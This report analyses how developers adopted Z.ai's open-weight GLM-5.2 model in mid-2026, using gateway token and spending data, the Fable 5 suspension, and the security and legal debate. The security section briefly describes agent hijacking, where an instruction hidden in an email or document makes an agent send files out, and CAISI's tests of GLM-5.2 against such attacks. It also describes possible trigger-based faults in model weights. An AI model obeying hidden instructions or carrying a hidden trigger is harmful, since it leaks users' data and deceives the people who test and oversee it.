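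Tiezhen Wang, who formerly led Hugging Face's Asia-Pacific work, told Chen and Soni that GLM-5.2 had made open-weight models "plug-and-play". Companies could use it without fine-tuning (training a model further on examples of their own work), which requires specialist staff and suitable data.

Even so, Wang estimated that large companies usually need several months to migrate or upgrade their AI systems. Changing the address is a small part of that work, which also includes testing the new model on the company's own tasks, adjusting prompts, reviewing the host's contract and watching for problems among users. Even Lindy, a small company, spent several weeks on the last step. Start-ups and smaller companies were moving much faster than large corporations, according to Chen and Soni.

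Companies that already used an earlier GLM model had less to do. Innovative Solutions, an American technology company, had run its DarcyIQ product on GLM-5.1 through Fireworks since April. On the day Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, Innovative Solutions' chief technology officer, Travis Rehl, said the company was bringing the new model to all DarcyIQ customers.

The technology analyst Poe Zhao told Chen and Soni that companies using Claude or GPT models would probably send some of their work to GLM-5.2 and leave the rest with Anthropic or OpenAI.

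## June and July 2026: how much developers used it

By mid-July, GLM-5.2 accounted for about 6% of the tokens on OpenRouter, more than any single Claude model. Anthropic still received most of what customers spent on Vercel's gateway, and most of the companies that spoke publicly about using GLM-5.2 also used other models.

### The Reuters report of 2 July

Chen and Soni wrote that Silicon Valley was "buzzing" about GLM-5.2's coding and agent abilities, and some experts told them it was a "mini DeepSeek moment". Sridhar Ramaswamy, chief executive of the data company Snowflake, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had praised the model. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said developers around the world increasingly saw a significant risk in relying only on closed American models.

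The main evidence of use in Chen and Soni's article was that GLM-5.2 "now ranks above Anthropic's models" on OpenRouter. The article gave no token counts for GLM-5.2 or Anthropic's models, and praise from executives doesn't show how much anyone used GLM-5.2.

### GLM-5.2 and Claude on OpenRouter

The Reuters claim was correct for individual models. The Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 calculates weekly totals from OpenRouter's data. Its article *23.45万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续十周领跑，包揽榜单前六* (宋, 2026) ranked GLM-5.2 fifth for the week of 29 June to 5 July, with 2.58 trillion tokens. Chinese models took the first six places, so no Claude model can have ranked higher than seventh.

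GLM-5.2 had only just moved ahead. Two weeks earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 was eighth with 1.69 trillion tokens (宋, 2026, *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑*), and GLM-5.2 was outside the top ten with about 1.27 trillion. The GLM-5.2 figure is calculated from the next week's report, which lists 2.11 trillion tokens and a 66% increase (宋, 2026, *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%*).

Anthropic's models combined probably still had much more traffic than GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter, which ranks each model separately. For the week of 8 to 14 June, 每日经济新闻's *18.42万亿Token，中国AI大模型周调用量连续七周领跑* (2026) ranked Anthropic's combined traffic second, between DeepSeek's 7.72 trillion tokens and MiniMax's 4.68 trillion. Anthropic's weekly traffic would have had to fall by at least 45% in three weeks to match GLM-5.2's.

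Weekly usage of GLM-5.2 kept growing until the middle of July, when it peaked at 3.65 trillion tokens (宋, *调用量连续八周增长！中国大模型单周包揽全球前五*, 2026). By the week ending 2 August, it had fallen by about a fifth (每日经济新闻, *中国AI大模型调用量连续十四周领跑*, 2026).

| Week | GLM-5.2's tokens | Share of OpenRouter's tokens | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–21 June | about 1.27 trillion | 2.7% | below 10th |
| 22–28 June | 2.11 trillion | 4.5% | 7th |
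| 29 June–5 July | 2.58 trillion | 5.5% | 5th |
| 6–12 July | about 3.20 trillion | 6.1% | 5th |
| 13–19 July | 3.65 trillion | 5.9% | 5th |
| 20–26 July | about 3.28 trillion | 5.7% | 4th |
| 27 July–2 August | 2.89 trillion | 5.1% | 5th |

The approximate figures come from the percentage changes the newspaper published for neighbouring weeks. For 20 to 26 July, 东方财富网's *14.1倍领先！中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球* (2026) lists 3.17 trillion tokens for GLM-5.2, the same figure as for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ranks one place lower. This looks like a copying error, because the percentage changes before and after that week both imply about 3.28 trillion.

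These totals are firmer evidence of demand than some competitors' totals, because OpenRouter ranks free versions separately and the GLM-5.2 in these rankings was the paid version. Tencent's Hy3 led the ranking in mid-July with 11.5 trillion tokens in a week, but Tencent was giving it away, and 宋 warned that use of a free model doesn't show that developers will stay with it. When the free version left OpenRouter, its traffic fell by 85% in a week, although many users moved to the paid version.

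The week of 20 to 26 July was the first in almost a year with no Claude model in the top ten. The ranking overstates Anthropic's decline, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and its customers were dividing their traffic among more models.

### Fiftyfold growth on Vercel

Vercel said that GLM-5.2's daily token volume on its gateway grew about 50-fold between 16 June and the end of the month. Harpreet Arora, who runs Vercel's agent infrastructure, told CNBC that developers had adopted GLM-5.2 faster than any other model the company had tracked in 2026 (Quartz).

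Growth since launch day is a poor measure of how much developers used GLM-5.2, because only a few customers try a model in its first hours. Vercel did not publish the starting figure. Fiftyfold growth would mean 5 billion tokens a day if customers sent 100 million on 16 June, or 100 billion a day if they sent 2 billion. A more popular launch could have produced a smaller multiple, since more customers would have used the model on the first day.

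Measured growth depends heavily on the starting point. On OpenRouter, GLM-5.2's weekly tokens slightly less than tripled between its first week and its best one. Both gateways may have recorded similar demand, but starting with a whole week avoids using the tiny first day as the baseline.

GLM-5.2 ranked eleventh by tokens on Vercel in the last week of June and reached seventh on some days. In June as a whole, the four Chinese open-weight developers in Vercel's count had 29% of tokens. DeepSeek alone had 22.6%, which left about 6% for Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax combined.

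Many of GLM-5.2's new customers were probably only testing it on a few tasks. In its first full week on Vercel, the number of customers grew about 80-fold while daily tokens grew about 27-fold, so the average customer was sending about a third as many tokens as at the start.

GLM-5.2 handled 76% of the tokens that Vercel's customers sent to GLM models in June, although it was available for only half the month. Gemini 3.1 Pro, previously the fastest to replace older models in its family, did not reach a similar share until its second month.

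Existing GLM users switching versions can't explain all of this. Older models accounted for at most 24% of the GLM family's June tokens. Even if customers used all of those tokens before 16 June, they sent GLM models at least three times as many tokens in the second half of the month as in the first. GLM-5.2 used more tokens per task than GLM-5.1, perhaps twice as many, but even then the amount of work would have grown by at least 50%.

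### Why tokens and spending give different answers

GLM-5.2 could process more tokens than a Claude model and still bring in less money. On 27 July, *Yeltsin in the AI Aisle* (Tunguz, 2026) compared average daily traffic over a week for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on OpenRouter. The table below combines those counts with blended prices based on Artificial Analysis's mix of token types.

| | Tokens per day | Blended price per million | Estimated cost per day |
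|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 495 billion | $0.90 | $446,000 |
| Opus 4.8 | 199.6 billion | $3.85 | $768,000 |

GLM-5.2 had 71% of the tokens used across it and Opus 4.8, but only 37% of the spending. The true mix on OpenRouter may differ, but Opus 4.8 brings in more money than GLM-5.2 whenever its average token costs more than two and a half times as much.

Tunguz, an investor in technology companies, took these numbers as a sign that the market had split, with different buyers looking for low cost, speed or accuracy. But GLM-5.2 reasons at length, which raises its token count, so some of its lead over Opus 4.8 may reflect longer answers rather than more work.

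### Where the money went in July

Until July, Chinese open-weight models had gained a large share of token use on Vercel but very little of the spending. In June, they accounted for 29% of tokens and just under 4% of spending. In July, those shares rose to 36% and 8.6%, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

Z.ai and Moonshot, which had just released Kimi K3, accounted for more than 90% of the increase in spending share. Moonshot's share quadrupled to 2.3%, a gain of about 1.7 percentage points. That leaves roughly 2.5 to 3 points for Z.ai, probably mostly from GLM-5.2.

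DeepSeek accounted for a quarter of July's tokens, but its share of spending barely changed. Customers spent more than eleven times as much per token on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as on DeepSeek. Vercel concludes that these two were the first open-weight models to take over a meaningful part of the work that customers used to give to closed models. The prices support this, since customers with easy work could have used DeepSeek V4 Flash for far less. But they don't show which closed model, if any, GLM-5.2 replaced.

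Customers spent about 46% more on Anthropic's models through the gateway in July than in June. Total spending grew by 37%, and Anthropic's share of it rose from 61% to 65%. Fable 5's return at the start of July contributed to the increase. Google lost more of its spending share than any other large American developer.

Z.ai designed GLM-5.2 mainly for coding agents, where Anthropic was even stronger. Anthropic's share of spending on coding agents rose from 70% in May to more than 80% in July, which left less than a fifth for all its competitors, including Z.ai, OpenAI and Google. GLM-5.2 may have kept Anthropic from growing faster, but there is no sign in Vercel's totals that it took much of Anthropic's coding business.

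Vercel calculates spending from each developer's list price, not from customers' bills. This makes the companies comparable but leaves out large customers' negotiated discounts and lower prices from other hosts.

### What the gateways do not count

Gateways record only a small part of Anthropic's business. If all the Claude tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 8 to 14 June had sold at Opus 4.8's blended price, they would have brought in between $18 million and $30 million. Over a year that is at most about $1.5 billion, or 3% of the more than $47 billion in annualised revenue that Evans reported. Most of the rest comes from subscribers and from customers who buy from Anthropic directly or through a cloud company. OpenAI also has many direct customers whose usage the gateways don't record.

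Gateway counts also leave out some of GLM-5.2's use. Coding Plan subscribers' requests go straight to Z.ai, so no gateway counted any of the model's use in its first three days. Gateways also don't count requests from companies that run GLM-5.2 on their own machines or from customers who buy directly from Fireworks or another host. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* excludes even some requests sent through OpenRouter, because users can keep them private.

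In Vercel's figures for each developer, Z.ai's total also includes only the tokens it processes on its own machines, not those that other hosts process with GLM-5.2. The omitted amount could be large, because other hosts offered GLM-5.2 from the start. Z.ai's gain of 2.5 to 3 points on Vercel is therefore a minimum for its models, and it doesn't show how much the other hosts earned. OpenRouter's ranking counts each model's tokens whichever provider runs it.

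Nobody has published a total for all these channels. Gateway figures probably overstate GLM-5.2's importance in the whole market. Gateways make it easy to switch models, so a company comparing cheap models has more reason to pay for one than a company satisfied with Claude.

### How far OpenRouter's users represent companies

OpenRouter had more than 8 million users, mainly engineers, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. *China's cheap AI flood*, by the consultancy Sinolytics, notes that these users tend to be independent developers and start-ups, not large companies. Engineers may also use OpenRouter to test models that their employers would never allow on company code.

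American businesses on OpenRouter seem to have been no more cautious about Chinese models than other users were. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* puts the models' share of these businesses' tokens at about 60% by July. Among all users, the Chinese models in the top ten alone had 58% of the total in the week of 13 to 19 July. But a business that had ruled out Chinese models would have less reason to use OpenRouter, and Tencent's free offer inflated the total at the time.

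Vercel's gateway carries traffic from finished applications, so it reflects ordinary business use more closely. About one in eight of its enterprise customers used an open-weight model through it in June. That figure includes customers using American models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma, so the share using GLM-5.2 must have been lower.

Payment data from the finance company Ramp provide a check from outside the gateways. In July, 6.1% of Ramp's business customers that spent money on AI paid a model-serving platform, which gives access to open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026)). Some of the others may have used open-weight models through a large cloud company or on their own machines. Ramp's figure covers every model on the platforms, so it doesn't show how many customers chose GLM-5.2.

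### Companies that named GLM models

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, moved much of its AI work to cheaper Chinese models such as GLM and Kimi, according to Nikkei Asia. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote on 27 June that this and other steps had "cut our AI spend nearly in half".

Armstrong combined the change of models with other measures, so his figure doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 saved. He was also writing only eleven days after Z.ai opened the GLM-5.2 API. If Coinbase measured the saving over a month or more, much of it must have come from earlier models or the other measures. The figure is also the company's own, and Nikkei Asia cites no outside check of it.

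LaunchLemonade, which runs a platform for AI agents in regulated industries, told CNBC that GLM-5.2 had become one of its five most-used models, alongside Claude and ChatGPT. This is notable because banks and similar businesses have been among the most reluctant to use Chinese models. However, a top-five model could account for a third of the platform's traffic or only a few per cent.

Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used GLM-5.2 for his calendar, documents and email. When Kimi K3 was released in July, he moved many of his everyday tasks to it within days because it seemed "snappier" (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Meet the American techies who don’t care where ‘good enough’ AI models*). He was describing his own habits, not a decision by Mozilla. His case also shows that the ease of switching, which had helped GLM-5.2 win users in June,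 could lose them again a month later.

Innovative Solutions' upgrade from GLM-5.1 was a clearer commitment because it covered all DarcyIQ customers. Nikkei Asia also mentions that Airbnb and Uber had acknowledged using Chinese AI internally, but it doesn't link either company to GLM. Ramaswamy's praise does not mean that Snowflake had moved its own work to GLM-5.2.

### Adding a model without dropping Claude

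None of these companies reported replacing Claude or GPT models entirely with GLM-5.2. Lindy came closest to a full replacement, but it moved to DeepSeek and kept Claude for some tasks.

Poe Zhao had expected this, and so called GLM-5.2 a mini DeepSeek moment only in a "narrower, developer-centric sense". A company might use GLM-5.2 for routine code changes and switch to Opus 4.8 when GLM-5.2 fails.

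Vercel's July data fits his prediction. Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, and three in five changed at least a quarter. A quarter of the teams reduced their average cost per token by more than 30%, but another quarter, mostly teams that had been paying less than average, paid at least 20% more per token. Some companies were evidently moving easy work off expensive models, while others were finding tasks that their cheap model couldn't do.

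Executives gave the same reason for dividing the work. Krikorian compared using the best models for everyday jobs to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, leaving 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. In July, Anthropic alone still had 30% of the tokens on Vercel, far more than the 5% predicted for the two companies together.

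### Europe and other regions

There is much less evidence from outside the United States. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Chen and Soni that she had seen "some discussion among European companies" about whether they could use GLM-5.2 for business, but she named no company that had adopted it. European hosts offered the model, but this doesn't show how much demand there was for it.

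The rankings compiled from OpenRouter's data combine users from all countries, so GLM-5.2's 6% share in July is a worldwide figure. CNBC's series separates American companies from the rest, but it groups all Chinese models together. RAND's study compares countries, but it covers chatbot websites and ends ten months before GLM-5.2 appeared.

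## July 2026: what the return of Fable 5 shows about the ban's effect

The suspension of Fable 5 probably explains only a small part of GLM-5.2's uptake. Few developers had used Fable 5 long enough to depend on it, Chinese models were already becoming more popular, and use of GLM-5.2 kept growing after Fable 5 returned. The ban may also have made developers wary of American models in general, but that effect is much harder to measure.

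### Substitution and insurance

The order could have helped GLM-5.2 in two ways. Teams that lost Fable 5 on 12 June needed another model for the same work. Teams that had never used Fable 5 may have wanted a model that nobody could withdraw, after seeing that the US government could suddenly cut off access to an American closed model.

After the suspension ended, the only reason it still gave developers to use GLM-5.2 should have been insurance against another suspension. Teams that had been making do without Fable 5 could return to it from 1 July, but the government could still issue another order. Ben Evans' *5 July 2026* (2026) concluded that access to the best American models seemed to depend on "whoever's on top in the White House this week".

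Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, make the insurance argument at length. They point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They recommend open-weight models as one safeguard, alongside negotiated guarantees of access and the ability to run models on domestic machines. Their advice is for governments and doesn't show what developers did.

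Customers who wanted a backup didn't have to choose GLM-5.2. In *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) reports that Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected companies and governments to look at France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere as well as Chinese models. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI, another American supplier, to strengthen its cyber defences.

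### The case for a large effect

Some experts told Chen and Soni that the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had increased demand for GLM-5.2. Brian Tse described the insurance motive when he remarked on the risk of relying only on closed American models, but he gave no figures. David Sacks's comments are weaker support. He praised GLM-5.2's quality and warned that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down", but didn't say anyone had switched because of the order.

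Nikkei Asia reported that Chinese models handled 25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of June, more than double their total at the end of May and 78% more than American models. That puts the American total at about 14 trillion. Nikkei Asia concluded that the risk of sudden shutdowns had led more companies to adopt Chinese models.

The totals don't establish that. The article's headline is about American companies, but the totals appear to cover all of OpenRouter's users. The comparison also starts at the end of May and so includes almost two weeks of growth before the order. Chinese models gained at least 12.5 trillion weekly tokens in that month, and GLM-5.2, with about 2.1 trillion, accounted for at most 17% of the gain. Most of the rest must have gone to Chinese models that were cheaper than GLM-5.2 and had been on sale before the order.

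### Growth that began before the order

Chinese models processed less than half as many tokens as American ones on OpenRouter at the start of the year, but overtook them several times after February, according to Nikkei Asia. 宋 cites a newspaper count, limited to the top-ranked models, in which Chinese models had led for nine consecutive weeks by the week ending 28 June. That lead therefore began in the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before the order.

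*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, tracks OpenRouter's weekly traffic through June and argues instead that GLM-5.2 took most of the traffic Anthropic lost.

| Share of input tokens, by week | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 19.1% | 3.4% | 10.5% | 0% |
| 9–15 June | 20.7% | 2.9% | 8.7% | 0% |
| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 4.7% |
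| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 4.5% | 7.3% | 6.7% |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points after the week of the order, but Fable 5's launch had raised it that week. The share ended up only 1.5 points lower than in the week before the launch. Total traffic was growing, so Anthropic still handled about a fifth more tokens at the end of June than at the beginning. OpenAI's share rose after the order, so developers were probably not abandoning American closed models in general.

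The three American developers' combined share fell from 33% to 29.4% over the three weeks. It had already been falling for a year. 宋 cites the research group Exponential View, which put their share of OpenRouter's tokens at 72% in June 2025 and 33% in June 2026. That average loss of 0.75 points a week would account for about 2.3 of the 3.6 points they lost in June. The order may have contributed to the other 1.3 points, but so may GLM-5.2's launch or ordinary variation. The post's shares are rough, because its counts seem to leave out some developers.

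DeepSeek's growth on Vercel's gateway is clearer evidence that cheap models could grow without the order. About two thirds of the rise in DeepSeek's share of tokens between April and July came before Fable 5 launched.

### How much work Fable 5 left behind

Fable 5 was available for about three days, spanning four calendar dates. By the end, Vercel reported, its gateway was sending the model 22 requests for every 100 it sent to Opus 4.8. That was fast growth for such an expensive model, but it meant a substitute had little work to take over.

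By a rough calculation, work displaced from Fable 5 could account for only a small share of GLM-5.2's use on OpenRouter. Opus 4.8 handled 1.69 trillion tokens there in the week of 15 to 21 June. If Fable 5 had handled 22% as many, its total would have been about 370 billion a week. Even if all of those tokens had moved to GLM-5.2, they would have made up only 18% of its total in the last full week of June and 10% at its peak in July.

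This estimate applies Vercel's ratio to another gateway and assumes that all requests had the same number of tokens. It also assumes that Fable 5 would not have kept growing. On the other hand, it assumes that every Fable 5 user chose GLM-5.2, although Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were still on sale.

Claude users had tended to stay with Claude in the past. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied daily OpenRouter traffic around three model releases in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of comparable models from other developers didn't visibly change. If Fable 5's users behaved the same way, most of them went back to Opus 4.8.

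Before 16 June, API customers who wanted a replacement from Z.ai could have used GLM-5.1. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.1 averaged about 63 billion input tokens a day before the order, but 42 billion on Saturday 13 June, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday. Weekend traffic is usually lower, and GLM-5.1 was much weaker than Fable 5, but the order alone didn't send developers to Z.ai.

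The traffic arrived when Z.ai launched GLM-5.2. On 16 June, GLM-5.1 jumped to 232 billion tokens, while GLM-5.2 had 30 billion. By 19 June, GLM-5.1 was back near its old level and GLM-5.2 had 265 billion. Some tools may have sent requests to the older model until the new one was widely available, but according to the post, no logs were found that could confirm this.

### What happened after 1 July

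Vercel found that when Fable 5 returned, the model's daily volume on its gateway went back almost exactly to the level before the suspension. The three-week absence had not reduced overall demand for Fable 5, even though GLM-5.2 was available for two of those weeks. But nine in ten of the teams using Fable 5 in July had not used it before.

The share of teams that were new doesn't show how many of the original teams had left. Suppose 1,000 teams used Fable 5 in June. If all of them came back and 9,000 others joined, nine in ten would be new. The proportion would be the same if only 100 came back and 900 others joined. Vercel didn't publish how many teams came back or how many joined.

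But the original teams must have been sending less work to Fable 5, since the total was about the same and now included the newcomers' work. Some may have moved that work to GLM-5.2. Others may have found Opus 4.8 good enough at half the price, or tried Fable 5 out of curiosity in its first days and had no further use for it.

Fable 5 quickly reached 13.2% of all spending on the gateway, second only to Opus 4.8. Customers were evidently still willing to pay for an American model that the government had just banned. But this share doesn't show whether they also kept GLM-5.2 as a backup in case of another ban, because a team could do that and still spend as much on Fable 5 for its hardest work.

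GLM-5.2 also kept growing, with its weekly tokens on OpenRouter rising by 41% between the week of Fable 5's return and the middle of July. Z.ai's share of spending on Vercel rose too, but part of that increase came from GLM-5.2 having been on sale for only half of June. The OpenRouter growth is better evidence that GLM-5.2 was not just a stand-in for Fable 5. It fits both the price explanation and the insurance explanation, because GLM-5.2 was still cheap and another order was still possible.

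American companies didn't return to American models in large numbers either. eWeek cites an estimate that Chinese models accounted for 63% of these companies' OpenRouter tokens in the first week of July, and Fortune gives 57% for one week that month. Both are above the 46% that CNBC reported as the highest weekly share up to early July, although the figures may come from different methods.

July differed from June in more ways than the return of Fable 5. O'Reilly (2026) reports that Anthropic had also launched Claude Sonnet 5, which was much cheaper than Opus and, according to Anthropic, nearly as capable as Opus 4.8. The law firm Steptoe notes that Fable 5 came back with a new safety filter. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions after 7 July, then extended access to 12 July. Some of the new teams on Vercel may have been subscribers who now had to pay by the token.

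### Price, quality and access

A low list price alone can't explain GLM-5.2's rise, because GLM-5.1 had the same list price. GLM-5.1 processed about 63 billion input tokens a day on OpenRouter in early June, and the two models together processed about 330 billion a day by the end of the month. GLM-5.2 uses more tokens per task, but probably not five times as many. The new model attracted developers because it was close to Opus 4.8 at a price that had previously bought a much weaker model.

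Use of new models often grows this quickly even when no rival is withdrawn. In all three of Fradkin's cases, use jumped soon after release, then levelled off or grew more slowly within a few weeks. GLM-5.2 followed a similar pattern, with use growing fastest in its first two weeks and peaking in its fifth.

Companies that explained their use of Chinese models mostly talked about cost. Lindy's Flo Crivello told NPR that DeepSeek was "just 10x cheaper", and Coinbase's Brian Armstrong emphasised that his company's AI bill had fallen. DoorDash's chief technology officer, Andy Fang, said the company gave "lower-level work" to Moonshot's Kimi and got better quality for less money, according to Fortune. These executives' silence about the order is only modest evidence that it didn't matter to them, since they may prefer not to criticise Washington in public.

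Payment data from Ramp show no sudden change in June. The share of AI-spending businesses that paid a model-serving platform rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, about a quarter of a point a month (Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*). It rose another 0.3 points in July, close to the earlier pace. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose 1.4 points to 42.4% in June, during the suspension, and reached 43.5% in July (Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*). These figures only record whether a company paid a supplier, so they would not reflect a company moving half its tokens elsewhere while keeping its Anthropic account.

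Ramp's data also suggest that few businesses needed Fable 5. In July, the model accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent on its models, according to Fortune. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that businesses would not pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one was good enough.

Price and quality together explain GLM-5.2's uptake better than the loss of access to Fable 5 does. Developers replacing Fable 5 can account for only a small part of it. Some companies may have tested GLM-5.2 sooner, or kept it as a backup, in case they lost access to other models, and the publicity around the order probably helped too. The available data isn't enough to measure either effect.

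### Data that could separate the causes

Fradkin warns that a before-and-after comparison works only if nothing else of similar importance happens at the same time. In June, the order, GLM-5.2's launch and its low price for a model of that quality all reached developers within five days. Better gateway totals wouldn't separate the three, because every total combines their effects.

The histories of individual teams could reveal how much substitution there was. Economists measure it with a diversion ratio, which in this case would be:

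Diversion ratio = extra GLM-5.2 tokens caused by losing Fable 5 / Fable 5 tokens lost

If teams lost 100 billion tokens of Fable 5 work and sent GLM-5.2 20 billion more than they otherwise would have, the ratio of added GLM-5.2 use to lost Fable 5 use would be 0.2. A gateway could estimate what they would otherwise have sent by comparing them with similar teams that had used only Opus 4.8. It would have to check how quickly both groups had adopted earlier models, because people who try Fable 5 in its first three days are likely to try GLM-5.2 early too.

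Comparing countries could help measure how far companies took up GLM-5.2 as insurance against another ban. The order named foreign nationals, so a company in Germany had more reason to fear another order than a company in Texas, although both paid the same price per token. If GLM-5.2 grew faster in Germany than in the United States after 12 June, that would point to insurance, provided that German companies had not also taken up GLM-5.1 or DeepSeek V4 faster than American ones. RAND made such a comparison for chatbot websites, but nobody has published one for GLM-5.2's API traffic.

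Where a company runs GLM-5.2 would also be evidence of why it chose the model. A company worried about losing access has good reason to avoid Z.ai's own API and use an independent host or its own machines, while one that cares only about price would use whichever option had the cheapest tokens.

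## July to November 2026: security concerns and the response in Washington

A company that runs GLM-5.2 on American machines avoids sending its data to Z.ai and most of the legal trouble the Entity List could cause. It still can't rule out hidden faults in the model, and some of its customers may refuse Chinese technology wherever it runs. Members of Congress and US security agencies repeatedly warned about Chinese models in the second half of 2026, but as of early December no federal rule generally barred private companies from using them.

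### Data and Chinese law

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. If a developer sends code to Z.ai, the Chinese authorities may be able to demand it, whatever Z.ai promises its customers. A coding agent can send much of a project's source code. Z.ai sells through a Singapore company, but its privacy policy allows data to be transferred to affiliates elsewhere.

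Companies that rent GLM-5.2 from an American host or run it on their own machines don't send prompts to Z.ai. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the two House committees that investigated Chinese models, though critical of GLM-5.2, said that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when a company runs the models on American servers.

An agent can still leak data from an American server, because some of the commands its harness runs reach the internet. In an attack called agent hijacking, someone hides an instruction in an email or document that the agent reads, for example telling it to send a file to an outside address. American models are vulnerable to this too.

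The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested GLM-5.2 against such attacks in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly known attacks the center tried succeeded. The center then used an automated system to devise new ones. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than other open-weight models but not as long as American closed ones. This second test covered only one malicious task, so it is weaker evidence. The center ran its own copy of the model, so the results apply better to companies that do the same than to users of Z.ai's API.

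Companies that run the model themselves also have to control who can use it, keep logs and watch for misuse, as eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out. But their security staff can use it on vulnerability reports and other material that cannot easily leave internal systems.

### Hidden faults in the weights

Companies learn about a model mostly by testing it, because nobody can read 753 billion parameters and work out everything the model will do. Tests can miss faults that appear only in rare conditions. For example, a developer could train a model to write sound code except when a prompt contains a particular name. In a November report published by the House Homeland Security Committee, two committee chairmen warned that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

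There is little direct evidence about GLM-5.2. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) mentions independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt referred to a politically sensitive topic, but it doesn't name the models. The American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials for a June report on code from Chinese models. According to Enterprise DNA, the consultancy tested models from Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, but none from Z.ai.

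Less secure code is a problem for the customer whatever its cause, but it does not prove sabotage. Chinese developers train their models to avoid certain political topics, and that training could make a model behave oddly whenever such a topic comes up, even in a programming task.

Moving GLM-5.2 to an American server doesn't solve this problem, because the host runs the same weights. A company can limit the damage by reviewing the code the model writes before using it, as it should with code from any model. Downloading the weights does have one advantage, which is that Z.ai cannot change a company's copy after the company has tested it.

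### What the Entity List forbids

The Entity List, part of the US Export Administration Regulations, restricts only what people supply to Z.ai. Section 744.11 requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer goods, software or technology under US control to a listed organisation. Downloading GLM-5.2 doesn't supply Z.ai with anything. Section 734.7 also exempts most software and technology that its owner has published without restrictions on further distribution, as Z.ai did with the weights.

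The list therefore doesn't stop an American company from downloading GLM-5.2, modifying it or selling a product that contains it. It also doesn't stop the company from renting the model from an American host or paying Z.ai.

Sending Z.ai private code is riskier. Unpublished source code from an American company normally falls under the export regulations, even if it does nothing sensitive. A prompt containing such code could count as an export if it reaches a listed company. For developers using Z.ai's own API, the risk therefore depends on where the prompts go and whether the listing covers the Singapore seller. Kasanmascheff (2026) also linked the Entity List to data sent through Z.ai's services in *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens*.

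The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 because it believed the company's AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. A bank's compliance department may reject a model simply because its supplier is listed, even where using the model is legal.

### Customers who refuse Chinese models

Some customers object to a model's origin, so running Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on American servers may not satisfy them. A software company that sells to banks or defence contractors may have to tell them which models process their data, and could lose the sale if it uses GLM-5.2.

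Until now, sellers have often been able to avoid saying which models their products use. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model, according to IANS. The House chairmen want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, so that buyers can check before they sign a contract.

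Sellers can respond by offering a choice of models, as Lindy did by keeping Claude Sonnet available. But they then have to test their product on both models, which uses up some of the savings.

### Dependence on Z.ai's future terms

The House chairmen warned that models that start out cheap can become "costly to depend on and harder still to replace". They pointed to new Chinese licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also cited reports that Beijing had considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

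Neither change would take away a copy of GLM-5.2 that a company already has, because the MIT licence still applies to it. However, the company could lose access to later versions and be left with an ageing model, even if it runs GLM-5.2 on American machines.

How hard it is to stop using the model depends on how deeply a company has built it into its product. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately.

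### Distillation and the September advisory

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers often do this legitimately, for example to make a small version of their own large model. The dispute is about Chinese companies that took answers from American models without permission.

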